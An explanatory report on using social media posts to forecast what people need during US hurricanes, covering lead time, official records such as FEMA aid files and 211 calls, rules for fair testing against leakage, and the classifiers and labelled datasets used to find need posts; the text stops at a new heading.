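# Forecasting what people need during hurricanes from social media posts: evidence and limits

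## What relief planners must predict, and what posts might tell them

Forecasting needs from social media is a branch of disaster research in which researchers try to estimate, from posts written around the time of a hurricane, which supplies and services people will want, where and when. The field dates from about 2012, and most of its data comes from Twitter (now X). Its methods range from counting keywords to classifying each post with large AI models. Researchers hope the forecasts will be used by the people who move goods in a disaster, from state emergency managers to charities and fuel distributors.

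On 6 September 2017, four days before Hurricane Irma reached Florida, the state's retail federation described shortages of petrol and bottled water from Pensacola to Key West, according to WFSU's *Irma Breaking Intensity, Retail Sales Records* (2017). By 8 September, 60 per cent of filling stations in Gainesville and 40 per cent in Miami had no fuel, according to Boise State Public Radio (2017). People in Florida posted about the shortages as they happened. One post began, "The shelters are full, there is no gas," and another read, "Gas stations out of gas, water shelves empty, stores and airports closed." Khare, He and Batta (2019) quote both posts in *Predicting gasoline shortage during disasters using social media* and ask whether messages like them could reveal a current shortage and forecast the next one.

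The person who wrote that second post had food and wine at home and nothing left to do but wait. The post is decent evidence that shelves were empty, but poor evidence that anyone at that address needed a delivery. A need post is one saying that someone lacks, seeks or will soon require a good or service. Many posts about scarcity come close to this definition but don't meet it.

### What people want as a storm passes

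Niles, Emery and colleagues (2019) point out in *Social media usage patterns during natural hazards* that forecasters can often predict a hurricane's track up to a week ahead, whereas tornado warnings typically come about 15 minutes ahead. The longer warning for hurricanes leaves time for an approach stage before landfall, when the storm's centre crosses the coast. The aftermath can then last for months.

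As a hurricane approaches, people want supplies they can buy and store, such as bottled water, food, batteries, torches, sandbags, and fuel for cars and generators. Those who leave also want somewhere to stay inland. Around landfall, people mainly need shelter, rescue and urgent medical care, and for some hours almost nobody can deliver anything. Afterwards they need a wider range of things again, but different ones from before the storm, such as safe drinking water, cooked meals, electricity, medicines and repairs.

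People's needs changed within a few days during Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. On Friday 9 October, residents of Panama City, Florida, were filling sandbags. By that evening, more than 365,000 customers in Florida and Alabama had no power, and one utility had told its customers to boil their water (Bates, Megnien and Seewer, 2026, *Residents in Florida's Panhandle urged to take shelter as Hurricane Isaias approaches*). The storm hit the western Panhandle that night at category 2 on the five-step scale of wind strength (Stones, 2026, *Hurricane Isaias updates*). By Monday, people in Pensacola were queuing for supplies and hot meals, many of them still without electricity (WFTV, 2026, *Pensacola residents line up for supplies as Hurricane Isaias recovery continues*).

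Outages determine how long the aftermath lasts. *Disaster preparedness and disaster response* (Beatty, Shimshack and Volpe, 2018) includes outage data for 14 hurricanes between 2002 and 2012. On average, the grid was fully restored 6.9 days after the first disruption. Boil-water notices typically last several days and can last weeks after a severe storm.

The topics people post about shift in roughly the same order. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied posts from Hurricane Harvey in *Forecasting People's Needs in Hurricane Events from Social Network*. They found that people posted about food, power, supplies and petrol two days before the storm arrived. The words "rescue", "help" and "trap" became more common from 27 August as the flooding took hold, and "donation" and "volunteer" were the most common as the storm faded. Planners should be cautious about those last two words, since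 they can come from people offering help as easily as from people who need it.

Six storms recur in this research:

| Storm | Landfall | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Sandy | 29 October 2012 | New Jersey, with the worst damage there and in New York |
| Harvey | 25 August 2017 | Texas coast, then days of flooding around Houston |
| Irma | 10 September 2017 | Florida Keys, then south-west Florida |
| Maria | 20 September 2017 | Puerto Rico, after striking the US Virgin Islands |
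| Helene | 26 September 2024 | Florida's Big Bend, then severe inland flooding in North Carolina |
| Milton | 9 October 2024 | Florida's west coast, near Sarasota |

Sources disagree on the date of Irma's Florida landfall. Khare and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues give 9 September, but the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Irma Tropical Cyclone Update* (2017) puts the landfall at Cudjoe Key at 9:10 am on 10 September. Irma was then at category 4, and it came ashore again in the south-west of the state at category 3, according to the center's later report, *Hurricane Irma* (Cangialosi, Latto and Berg, 2021). A one-day error can put posts in the wrong group when a study sorts them into "before" and "after".

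### Why lead time decides whether a forecast is useful

A forecast estimates a future quantity using only the information available when the forecast is issued. Its lead time is the interval between its issue and the time it refers to. A nowcast estimates the present situation before slower records become available. Planners can use a nowcast, for instance, to find the neighbourhoods that lost water this morning when the official count will take a week, but they need a forecast to send supplies before a shortage begins.

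A forecast is useful to relief planners only if its lead time exceeds the time it takes to decide what to send, load it and drive it there. (The National Academies' *Strengthening Post-Hurricane Supply Chain Resilience* (2020), a study of the 2017 storms, also uses "lead time" for the wait between a request and its delivery, which is called "delivery time" here.) Hurricane Irma showed that delivery time can be long even when the goods are close by. The Florida Department of Transportation's *Hurricane Irma's Effect on Florida's Fuel Distribution System and Recommended Improvements* (2018) concludes that the state had enough fuel before landfall but too few trucks and drivers to distribute it. About 6.8 million people were evacuating, and stations went from full to empty in as little as two hours. Companies brought in drivers from as far away as Arizona because training a new driver and clearing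 them to enter a port can take up to four weeks. The ports, which take in over 90 per cent of Florida's fuel, began to close on 8 September.

By that timetable, a post on 8 September about a dry pump came far too late for planners to bring in another barge or train a driver. It might still have helped a dispatcher choose where to send an already loaded truck, provided the truck could get through the evacuation traffic.

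So suppliers act on the weather forecast, before demand appears. Two days before Isaias was expected to make landfall, World Central Kitchen's *First Alert* (2026) announced that the charity was placing teams across the south-eastern United States. *Hurricane Isaias Tracks Toward U.S. Gulf Coast* (Lewis, 2026) reports that the medical charity Direct Relief already had aid waiting in several states. According to *How Home Depot prepares critical supplies before Isaias makes landfall* (Dillon, 2026), the hardware chain was working around the clock to get essential supplies to threatened communities.

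The earlier planners send supplies, the less certain they can be about where the storm will hit. An old rule of thumb that Beatty and colleagues use puts the average error in a storm's forecast position at about 100 nautical miles one day ahead, 200 at two days and 300 at three. The National Hurricane Center has changed its exact figures over the years, but forecasts are still less accurate further ahead. Forecasters first expected Irma to hit Miami and the east coast, but it came ashore in the Keys and near Naples. Planners who send supplies three days ahead may therefore stock the wrong coast, but if they wait for certainty, they will be too late to deliver. To be useful before landfall, posts would need to add information that the track forecast and a population map do not already supply.

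### Need, concern, demand, shortage and damage

Studies in this field often merge five quantities that can point in different directions.

Need is what people require to stay safe and well, whether or not they ask for it or can pay for it. Beatty and colleagues cite an estimate that after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, a quarter of the population of Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi had no access to pure water throughout September.

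A stated concern is whatever people choose to write about. Nguyen and colleagues count any post that expresses a concern as a need post, then extract its nouns, verbs and adjectives. The most frequent "need" in their Irma data was the word "advisory", which they attribute to people sharing the National Hurricane Center's numbered bulletins. For Sandy, the list included "hope" and "god". Planners may learn a good deal about people's state of mind from those words, but not which supplies to send.

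Market demand is what people try to buy, and during Irma it far exceeded need. An industry spokesman said in CSP Daily News' *3 Fuel Updates From Hurricane Irma* that people in all 67 Florida counties bought fuel, water and food as if the storm were heading toward them.

A shop or station has a shortage when buyers want more than it has to sell. Khare and colleagues report that 46 per cent of Tallahassee's stations had no fuel on 8 September. At the time, the city was off the predicted path and outside the three-day cone, the zone forecasters draw around the storm's likely track.

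Physical damage covers what wind and water break. Fortune (2024) reported that at a condominium complex in Venice, Florida, Milton flooded apartments that contractors had gutted and dried after Helene. The two storms came 13 days apart, so a photograph of a ruined kitchen is not enough to identify which one caused the damage.

Sales data show that demand can badly misrepresent need. Beatty and colleagues matched supermarket records of bottled water, batteries and torches to hurricane forecasts and landfalls. Before landfall, purchases rose somewhat more in wealthier, whiter and coastal areas. After landfall, they rose much more sharply in poorer, less educated and African American areas, even though officials were telling everyone to stay off the roads. The researchers took the late purchases as a sign that those households had not stocked enough beforehand, since people who already have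 water have little reason to go out for it among downed power lines. If they are right, planners who estimated need with a model trained on pre-storm sales would send water to the people best able to look after themselves.

Shortages raise another problem, because the same words can describe different needs. "No gas" on 8 September meant that drivers had emptied the station's tank, so it needed a fuel delivery. On 12 September, the same words could mean that the station had a full tank but no electricity to run the pump, so it needed a generator. Formal requests can be unreliable too. The National Academies observe that elected officials often keep asking for relief supplies when nothing clearly shows that their communities need them, and that the deliveries can then tie up trucks and drivers that local shops need to reopen.

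### How researchers score an estimate

Ground truth is the record that researchers score a forecast against. It might be a set of posts labelled by hand, a count of empty filling stations, or an official record such as aid applications or helpline calls. This record may be incomplete. A baseline is a simple rival method that a model has to beat to show that it adds something. The most common baseline is persistence, which predicts that tomorrow will be the same as today.

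Suppose people in a county write 1,000 posts in a day, and 100 of them are need posts. A program flags 120 posts, of which 80 are need posts.

- Precision, the share of flagged posts that are right, is 80/120, or 0.67.
- Recall, the share of true need posts that the program finds, is 80/100, or 0.80.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73.

Accuracy, the share of all posts sorted correctly, would be 94 per cent here, but a program that flagged nothing would still score 90 per cent.

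The usual measure for forecasts of a number is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors, whether too high or too low. Suppose the count of stations without fuel in the same invented county is as follows.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 10 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Persistence | – | 10 | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| Model | – | 20 | 40 | 50 | 45 |

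The persistence baseline misses by 20, 20, 5 and 5 stations, a mean absolute error of 12.5. The model misses by 10, 10, 5 and 5, a mean absolute error of 7.5. The model does better only on Tuesday and Wednesday, when the count was climbing and a tanker could still have made a difference. If the researcher had started the test on Thursday, the model and the baseline would have tied.

### The chain from a need to a forecast

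Every method in this field assumes some version of the same sequence. A need arises, someone posts about it, software finds the post and works out where it refers to, and the posts are combined into a quantity that predicts later need.

A post may not show exactly where or when a shortage occurred. Khare and colleagues name this uncertainty as one of the two main difficulties of their problem, along with finding the posts. Of the 456,530 posts they collected from Florida before landfall, 2,805 were about petrol, or roughly six in every thousand. Their filter searched for words containing "gas", so it would have missed a complaint that the local Shell was "out of fuel".

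If N people in a town are in need, a share p of them post, and software finds and locates a share f of those posts, the count is N × p × f. Planners therefore need to know p and f to estimate N from the count. If p × f were the same in every town, raw counts would at least rank towns correctly, but people post at different rates in different towns, so the ranking can be wrong as well as the total.

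*Relief Supply-Demand Estimation Based on Social Media in Typhoon Disasters* (2024), a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes this part of the chain more fully than most. Its method extracts place names from Chinese microblog posts and grades the flooding they describe by depth and extent. It combines the grades into an index for each street or township, then uses a statistical model to estimate the index for flooded places that nobody wrote about. It then estimates how many people need relief and converts that figure into tents, folding beds and clothing. The method can estimate a need for tents even if no post requests one. That may well be sensible, since people caught in a flood have more urgent things to write about, but it means the supply figures are inferred from flooding rather than from what people say they need.

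The last step, prediction, requires posts to precede need by some regular interval. Niles and colleagues tracked 39 words and phrases through five American disasters in a random 10% of all public Twitter messages. Use of "food stamps" rose nearly a week after Sandy, on the day of a presidential election, and they could not tell which event was responsible. Use of "supermarket" seems more promising because it rose two to three days before Sandy struck, but when Hurricane Irene came up the same coast a year earlier, it rose only once the storm was under way.

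## Official records used to check a forecast, and the rules of a fair test

If posts about bottled water rise on a Tuesday, researchers need a separate record to check whether people ran short of water on the Wednesday. In the United States, they usually use official records, which governments and relief bodies keep for their own purposes and did not design to measure need. For example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) records who applied for aid to decide whom to pay.

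Three of the official records come from phone lines. Americans dial 911 in an emergency, 311 for city services such as clearing drains and debris, and 211 for free referrals to charities and public programmes.

| Record | What it counts | Smallest area | Delay | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA aid applications | Households that applied after a declared disaster | Census block group | At least 30 days after the declaration | Undeclared counties; people who never apply |
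| Flood insurance claims | Flooded buildings with a federal policy | Census block group | A month or more | Uninsured and privately insured homes; wind damage |
| 211 calls | Requests for help or a referral | ZIP code | Hours on some local dashboards, otherwise months | People with no working phone, or who don't know the number |
| 311 calls | Requests for city services | Address or ZIP code | Varies by city | People outside the city limits |
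| 911 calls | Emergency calls answered | Address or phone position, seldom public | None for dispatchers, often months for researchers | People whose calls fail |
| Shelter counts | People staying in known shelters | Shelter, though often public only by state | About a day | People in cars, hotels or relatives' homes |
| Power outages | Customer accounts without electricity | County or utility area | Minutes to hours | Utilities that don't report |
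| FEMA daily briefings | Federal operations and state totals | Usually the state | About a day | Differences within a state |
| National Hurricane Center storm reports | Weather, deaths and damage | Weather station, town or county | Months | Most of what survivors lacked |

### Aid applications and flood insurance claims

FEMA's file of aid applications comes closest to a national record of what households lacked. Each row is one application to the Individuals and Households Program, which helps people meet basic needs after a disaster. The row gives the application date, the applicant's ZIP code and census block group (an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people), and yes-or-no answers on whether the household needed food, shelter or emergency items and whether its utilities were out. On 2 September 2026, FEMA's catalogue listed 25.9 million applications going back to 2002, in a file updated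 four days earlier.

Researchers can count the households in a neighbourhood that said they needed food, but they can't tell how much food they needed or on which day. A family that loses its kitchen on Sunday may not apply for aid until the following week.

The file covers only people who applied from a county in a federal disaster declaration, as FEMA explains in an archived copy of the data. If a county floods and gets no declaration, it has no applications, and a model that correctly predicted need there would appear to be wrong. The president decides whether to issue a declaration. An Associated Press analysis found that President Trump was taking longer to approve disaster aid and that denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states, according to Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026). A model trained on applications may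 therefore reflect political decisions about aid as well as storm damage.

FEMA had listed disaster aid requests awaiting a decision in its daily briefing since at least 2012, but it dropped the list in autumn 2026, according to Inland News Today's *Trump administration stops disclosing disaster aid requests* (2026). Without the list, it is harder for researchers to tell an undamaged county from one whose request is pending.

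Outreach and eligibility rules also affect the numbers. FEMA's survivor assistance teams go into damaged neighbourhoods and sign people up, which is one of the four ways of applying coded in the file. The places they visit will probably show more applications for the same amount of damage. FEMA doesn't give this aid for damage to a second home, and it also turns down applicants because they have insurance, haven't sent the right documents or didn't respond when the agency contacted them. A household without the right documents may be just as hungry as one with them, so a count of only approved applications partly measures who completed the paperwork.

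Payments also depend on FEMA's budget. In April 2026, during a partial government shutdown, the agency said it would pause any work that was not lifesaving (Bloomberg Government, *FEMA Starts Triaging Disaster Relief as Shutdown Drains Funds*, 2026).

Anyone repeating an older study needs to know which version of the file it used. According to FEMA's changelog, the agency froze version 1 in May 2025 and removed it that August. Version 2 adds many fields and renames some old ones.

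Flood insurance claims record the flood itself more precisely. Each claim under FEMA's National Flood Insurance Program gives the date water first entered the building and the value of the damage, according to the agency. The version released in 2023 added the depth of the water and how long it stayed. FEMA's *Frequently Asked Questions about NFIP Policies and Claims Data* says that the agency rounds each building's coordinates to one decimal place to protect policyholders. A tenth of a degree of latitude is about 11 kilometres, so researchers do better to use the census codes. FEMA updates the claims roughly monthly, with a further lag. The federal data catalogue still listed them in May 2026, though FEMA's *FIMA NFIP Redacted Claims* gives September 2025 as the date they were last modified.

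Most people without a federal policy do not appear in these claims. FEMA publishes an estimate of the share of homes that have one, which helps researchers see where the gaps are. But the estimate leaves out private flood insurance, and in some counties it exceeds 100 per cent because FEMA's inventory of buildings is incomplete. Even with a perfect estimate, researchers would have to guess how the uninsured fared. FEMA also turns down some aid applicants because they have insurance. Claims and approved applications therefore tend to come from different households, so a forecast could match one record well and the other badly.

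### Calls for help

Of the nine records, 211 calls show most directly which supplies and services people need. According to WashU Public Health's *Rich trove of data on social needs waits to be tapped*, about 16 million people call, text or chat with the service each year, and operators record each person's ZIP code and classify their reasons for calling using a standard list of over 10,000 needs. More than 200 separate agencies run the service (*From calls to action*), so a researcher studying a storm that crosses several states may have to ask several of them for data. Some agencies publish their own figures. For example, United Way of Greater Houston's *211 Disaster Data Dashboard* shows calls by date and ZIP code and the most common needs.

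Bame, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *Monitoring unmet needs*, studied 635,983 calls to 211 in Texas between August and December 2005, when Hurricanes Katrina and Rita struck the Gulf Coast. They found that 65 per cent of the calls concerned a primary disaster need:

- housing or shelter, 28 per cent of all calls
- health or safety, 18 per cent
- food or water, 15 per cent
- transport or fuel, 4 per cent.

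Calls surged during the evacuations and the immediate response, then stayed above their earlier level through the recovery. Most came from big cities, but once the researchers adjusted for population, the hot spots were smaller towns that took in evacuees and places along the evacuation routes. Katrina did its worst damage in Louisiana and Mississippi, so a forecast based only on damage would have missed the people who had fled to Texas.

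The calls are still an incomplete record of need. They peaked on Mondays and dropped steeply at weekends and on holidays, when people still need food. Callers may wait until other offices open. The small share of calls about transport and fuel is also odd, since Rita's evacuation was notorious for cars running out of petrol on the motorways out of Houston. Drivers may have seen no point in ringing a referral line for fuel.

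People also call about help they have heard is available. After Harvey, 51,596 people asked 211 for storm-related referrals, according to Government Technology. Many wanted Disaster SNAP, a temporary food benefit that people can claim only after the authorities open the programme. A jump in calls about it could therefore mean hunger had grown or the programme had just opened. Harvey-related requests fell from 21,233 in the first week to 1,801 about six weeks after the storm, but the decline doesn't show how many callers had got what they needed.

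People need a working phone to call 211. *Help-Seeking Patterns during Weather Events* (Sugg, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,303 calls to 211 from people without housing in southern Louisiana between 2014 and 2023, which included 12 hurricanes and tropical storms. From the day of landfall until two days later, calls were 23 per cent below normal, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 to 40 per cent below. On the coldest tenth of days, the same group called 22 per cent more than in mild weather.

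Sugg and colleagues presume that need rose during the storms. They suggest that power cuts and damaged networks stopped people from calling, or that shelters and emergency services took them in without a referral. Their data can't separate these explanations. They also applied each storm's dates to the whole region, including places it barely touched, so they may have misjudged the drop in calls where the storm hit. In Broward County, on Florida's south-east coast, calls by contrast rose by 81 a day after Irma, according to Landis, Fischer and colleagues (2023) in *Trends in 2-1-1 Calls During Public Health Emergencies, Overall and By Gender*. Irma came ashore elsewhere in the state, which may have left more of Broward's phones working.

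A fall in calls is especially a problem when testing a model built on social media, because when a mobile network fails, people can neither call 211 nor post. The model and the call record would both show little need, even if many people needed help, and the researcher would count their agreement as a success.

*CrisiSense-RAG* (Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi, 2026), a system for estimating flooding and damage, used 26,107 records from Houston's 311 line for city services between 20 August and 10 September 2017, covering 125 ZIP codes. The records include reports of flooding, debris and damaged infrastructure. They can help locate a flood, but they contain little information about who lacked food, and people outside the city limits have to call someone else.

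Calls to 911 are a closer measure of life-and-death need. Dispatchers see them immediately, but researchers usually have to ask each local call centre for its records and may be refused. In a major flood, so many people may call at once that some can't get through, and the number of answered calls then reflects how many operators were on duty. Several people may also report the same family on a roof, so calls can outnumber the rescues needed.

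### Shelters, power, briefings and storm reports

A shelter count can't rise once the shelters are full, however many more people arrive. One of the Floridians quoted earlier wrote, "The shelters are full." The count also leaves out most of the places where displaced people stay. FEMA's aid file has 16 codes for an applicant's current location, including cars, tents, hotels, churches and relatives' homes, and only one is for a mass shelter.

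Power outage figures depend less than the other records on people asking for help, so they are a useful check on calls and applications. Utilities usually report them within hours, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory has released county figures for 2014 to 2022, recorded at 15-minute intervals. But utilities count customer accounts rather than people. An empty holiday home counts as much as a household that relies on an oxygen machine, and one account can cover a whole building. The figures show where the power is out, but researchers still have to work out how many people need ice, water or a generator as a result.

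FEMA's daily briefings put several of these figures in one place. As of November 2026, the agency's National Watch Center was still publishing them each morning. FEMA's *Daily Operations Briefing* (2026) for 1 June, the first day of the Atlantic hurricane season, listed no new incidents, two weather disturbances in the eastern Pacific and five approved disaster declarations. During a hurricane, the briefings typically add state totals for shelters and outages, along with the teams and supplies FEMA is sending.

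Those deliveries record what was supplied, not what people needed, though they are convenient as ground truth because they come in the units planners use, such as litres and meals. If FEMA sends 50 truckloads of water because its nearest warehouse held 50, a model that predicts 50 would be scored as perfectly accurate whether people needed 20 or 200. The National Academies also found that officials keep requesting supplies without clear evidence of need, so a model trained on past deliveries would learn to repeat the excess.

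The National Hurricane Center's storm reports are the most careful of these records, but also the slowest to appear. The center's forecasters reconstruct each storm's track, winds, rainfall and flooding, and summarise the deaths and damage. *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues, 2026) describes such reports as retrospective and labour-intensive. Researchers can use them to check whether a town flooded or lost power, but the reports rarely give the number of people there who went without water on a given day.

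The records have different gaps, so a forecast that matches two of them is more convincing than one that matches only one. Power outages and 211 calls make a sensible pair, because when the phone network fails, people can't call 211, but power outages may still be recorded.

### Six rules for a fair test

A badly designed test is unreliable even when the official record is good. The most common fault is leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model during training, selection or input. The first four rules below guard against leakage, and the last two keep researchers from mistaking an unhelpful forecast for a good one.

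1. Freeze the inputs at the time of issue. A forecast issued at noon on Monday may use only the posts and records that the forecaster could have had at noon on Monday. FEMA's public file excludes disasters declared within the past 30 days, so nobody outside the agency could have fed yesterday's applications into a forecast. The file also changes after the storm, as FEMA adds new decisions to old applications. Hindsight can creep in through search terms too: someone who knows that volunteers with boats became the story of a flood will think to search for "boat". Xiao and colleagues took a sound precaution with their Harvey test by drawing the model's history of FEMA losses from 2010 to 2016, before the storm.

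2. Use forecast weather, not measured weather. On Monday nobody knows exactly where the storm will be on Wednesday or how much rain it will bring. A model that receives the true track skips the hardest part of the problem, and its score shows only how it would do if weather forecasts were perfect. The National Hurricane Center archives its old advisories, so researchers can use the forecast as it stood. Measured rain is fair in a nowcast, provided that the gauges had already reported it.

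3. Test on a storm absent from training. Posts from the same storm share place names, hashtags and often their entire text. Xiao and colleagues found that retweets made up about 57 per cent of some 24 million Harvey tweets. If a researcher splits such a collection at random, copies of the same message land in both the training set and the test set, and the model can score well by remembering them. A new storm also shows whether a pattern holds elsewhere, which the word "supermarket" failed to do between Irene and Sandy. Language models need a stricter version of the rule, because they may have read about a past storm before the test begins, as Jeong and colleagues found with Irma and Harvey.

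4. Choose the model without seeing the test record. Suppose a researcher tries 20 useless models, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of beating the baseline by luck. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the researcher then reports only the winner, it will look like a discovery. The same thing happens when someone tries several keyword lists, time lags or official records and keeps whichever gives the best result. Researchers can avoid this by making every choice on earlier storms and writing those choices down before they open the test record.

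5. Beat persistence and a weather-and-population model. Planners can run both without collecting any posts. The population figures matter because posts and calls are each more numerous where more people live, so maps of the two will look alike even if the posts contain no information about need. The cleanest test is to run the weather-and-population model twice, once with posts and once without. Persistence has to obey the first rule as well. If yesterday's figure isn't available yet, the baseline should repeat the latest one that is. For 211 calls, researchers should also try repeating the figure from the same day last week, because of the Monday peaks.

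6. Score quantities by place and day. A dispatcher has to send a certain number of pallets to a certain town by a certain morning. Suppose a model predicts that 900 households on the coast and 100 inland will need water, and the true figures are the other way round. The total of 1,000 is exactly right, and the trucks go to the wrong place. Totals over a whole storm can hide the same kind of error in time, with water arriving after the taps are back on.

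### A forecast that correlates well and loses to persistence

Researchers often report a correlation, as some did when they compared posts with the damage from Hurricane Sandy. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It doesn't depend on how large the numbers are, so a forecast can have a nearly perfect correlation and still be useless for deciding how much aid to send.

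In the invented example below, a county counts each day how many households ask for drinking water and publishes the figure that evening. The persistence baseline and a model based on posts each forecast the next day's figure.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 400 | 440 | 500 | 540 | 520 | 480 |
| Persistence | – | 400 | 440 | 500 | 540 | 520 |
| Model | – | 560 | 700 | 780 | 750 | 660 |

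The model's forecasts rise until Thursday and then fall, as the actual figures do, and the correlation between them is 0.997. The persistence forecast always lags by a day, and its correlation with the actual figures is only 0.67.

The size of the errors tells a different story. The model misses by 120, 200, 240, 230 and 180 households, a mean absolute error of 194. Persistence misses by 40, 60, 40, 20 and 40, a mean absolute error of 40. Researchers often combine the two errors into a skill score:

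skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ baseline's error)

A positive score means the model beats the baseline. Here the score is 1 − 194/40, or −3.85. Over the five days, a planner who followed the model would send water for 970 more household requests than the county received, while one who followed persistence would be 80 requests short in total.

Rescaling the model's forecasts is fair only if the researcher estimates the adjustment from earlier storms and shows that it still works on a new one. Multiplying each forecast by 0.446 and adding 188 cuts the average error to about two households, but those two numbers come from the test record, which breaks the fourth rule. An adjustment estimated from earlier storms may not work on a new one, because the share of people who post and the share of their posts that software finds can both change from one storm to the next.

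## Experiments on recognising need posts

A forecast based on need posts depends on software that can find them. Researchers can test this software without any official record by comparing its results with posts that people have sorted by hand.

### Following one post through the software

Researchers usually collect posts, remove duplicates, classify the rest, extract the item someone needs and find the place. In *NARMADA*, Hiware, Patro and colleagues (2020) built a system that does all this and then matches needs to offers of help. They tested it on posts from earthquakes in Nepal in 2015 and Italy in 2016, but the steps are much the same for a hurricane. One Nepal post began, "Urgent need of analgesic, antibiotics, betadiene, swabs in kathmandu!! Call for help", and gave a phone number and three hashtags.

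The researchers collected their Nepal posts by searching Twitter for "nepal quake". A keyword search is easy to run, but it misses posts that don't name the disaster, and someone posting that they have no running water may not name it. Researchers can instead collect posts by location. Belcastro, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) describe both methods in *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* and warn that geotags are often missing or wrong.

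Removing copies left 50,068 Nepal posts. *HumAID* (Alam, Qazi and colleagues, 2021) reports that this step cut its Hurricane Harvey collection from 632,814 posts to 97,034. The software counted the words and word pairs in each post and treated two posts as copies if their counts were similar enough. This stops a viral message from being counted thousands of times, but it may also count two neighbours who both write "we need water" as one.

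A classifier then sorts each post as a need, an offer or neither. The Kathmandu post is a need. To extract the items, the software analyses the grammar, looks for nouns attached to words such as "need" or "send", and checks them against lists of relief supplies from bodies such as the World Health Organization. It found all four medical items. It also looks for a number in front of each item, but this post had none, so the quantity stayed blank. It identified "kathmandu", "ktm" and "nepal" as places after checking an index of place names to confirm they were in Nepal.

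The resulting record lists four medical supplies, a city and a phone number. A relief worker would still have to call to find out how many swabs to send and to which part of Kathmandu.

The software did worse on a post from the Sindhupalchok district about women giving birth in a tent with no water and no toilet. It listed the items as "tent, delivery women, water", which included the tent the women already had and left out the toilet. Across all the need posts, the F1 score was 0.89 for items and 0.91 for places, but 0.76 for quantities.

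### From word counts to language models

The oldest classifiers count words. They learn from labelled posts how strongly each word indicates a category, then add up those weights for the words in a new post. The support vector machines that Nguyen and colleagues and Khare and colleagues used in their forecasting studies are of this type. Word counts largely leave out order and context, so "we have water" and "have we water" get the same counts.

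From about 2018, researchers turned to neural networks such as BERT, which Google had already trained on a large amount of general text. They fine-tuned these networks by continuing the training on labelled disaster posts. BERT represents each word based on the words around it. In the Nepal test, it reached an average F1 of 0.83 on needs and offers, against 0.72 for the best older network. On HumAID, the best of the original models was RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, with an average F1 of 0.78, according to ROC-HCI's *HumAID*, a summary of the dataset. That average gives more weight to larger categories. *HUMAID-NER* (2026) reports 0.70 to 0.75 for similar models when every category counts equally, which is the fairer figure for judging a small category such as requests.

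Language models can classify posts from written instructions, without labelled examples. Researchers also fine-tune them, as in *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* (2026), or use them to guide a classifier's training when labels are scarce, as in *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026).

Most of these scores come from training and testing on the same disasters, and they can fall sharply when a classifier is tested on a different one. Hiware and colleagues trained BERT on the Italian posts, ran it on the Nepal posts and found that only 32 of the 100 posts it ranked most likely to be needs were needs. Training on Nepal and testing on Italy also gave 32 out of 100. The Nepal earthquake was much more severe, and people there asked for many supplies that rarely appear in the Italian posts. A classifier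 trained on a mild hurricane could also perform poorly on a severe one.

### HumAID, CrisisMMD and MASH

Much of this research relies on a few public collections of labelled posts. HumAID is the largest of the Twitter collections below. *CrisisMMD* (Alam, Ofli and Imran, 2018) is an earlier collection of posts that contained images. *MASH* (Yao, Murzakhmetov and colleagues, 2025) covers the storms of 2024 and platforms other than Twitter.

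| | CrisisMMD | HumAID | MASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters | Seven in 2017, including Harvey, Irma and Maria | 19 from 2016 to 2019, including the same three storms | Mainly Helene and Milton, 2024 |
| Platforms | Twitter | Twitter | Reddit, TikTok, YouTube |
| Labelled posts | 16,097 | About 77,000 | 59,607 |
| Who labelled them | Paid online workers | Paid online workers | A language model, with human checks |
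| Category for requests | None | "Requests or urgent needs", about 2% | "Request", about 20% |

The CrisisMMD dataset is a poor test of recognising need because its closest category, "affected individuals", includes people who are just sitting outside as well as people queuing for aid or needing shelter. *Differential Attention for Multimodal Crisis Event Analysis* (2025) merges the dataset's categories into five, none of them for requests, so its scores don't measure how well a model finds requests.

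HumAID has a category for requests, but each post has only one label, even where several would fit. If someone writes that the roof has gone and the family needs a tarpaulin, the worker labelling the post has to choose between damage and need. The 2 per cent share doesn't measure how often people ask for help, because the researchers had already used a classifier to discard irrelevant posts and then sampled from each category to keep the collection reasonably balanced.

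Yao and colleagues left out X because it ended free academic access in 2023 and the paid tiers were too expensive. Some researchers still use X data, according to *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025). For MASH, the team searched the other three platforms for "hurricane" and the names of the two storms, then removed irrelevant posts, such as those about the Carolina Hurricanes hockey team. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, three times whether each post belonged in each category. If the answers differed, they had the model review its reasons and answer again, and people decided any cases that were still unclear.

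Three people then checked the labels on 1,500 posts. Their majority view on "Request" matched the model's label for at least 98 per cent of posts on every platform. Agreement may have been somewhat higher because they were checking existing labels rather than labelling the posts from scratch.

The share of posts labelled as requests is ten times as high in MASH as in HumAID, but this doesn't mean that ten times as many people were in need. A MASH post can have several labels, and the request category covers any post that asks for help, support or resources. Requests also tended to appear alongside political content, which Yao and colleagues attribute to people criticising the government's response or calling for policies to support victims. Such posts may be justified without asking for anything a dispatcher could send.

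The models found these requests moderately well. F1, averaged over requests and non-requests, was about 0.6 for three general models given instructions and about 0.74 for four fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models received only the text of the posts, and most of the posts were TikTok videos with an average of 21 words.

### Small language models on a laptop

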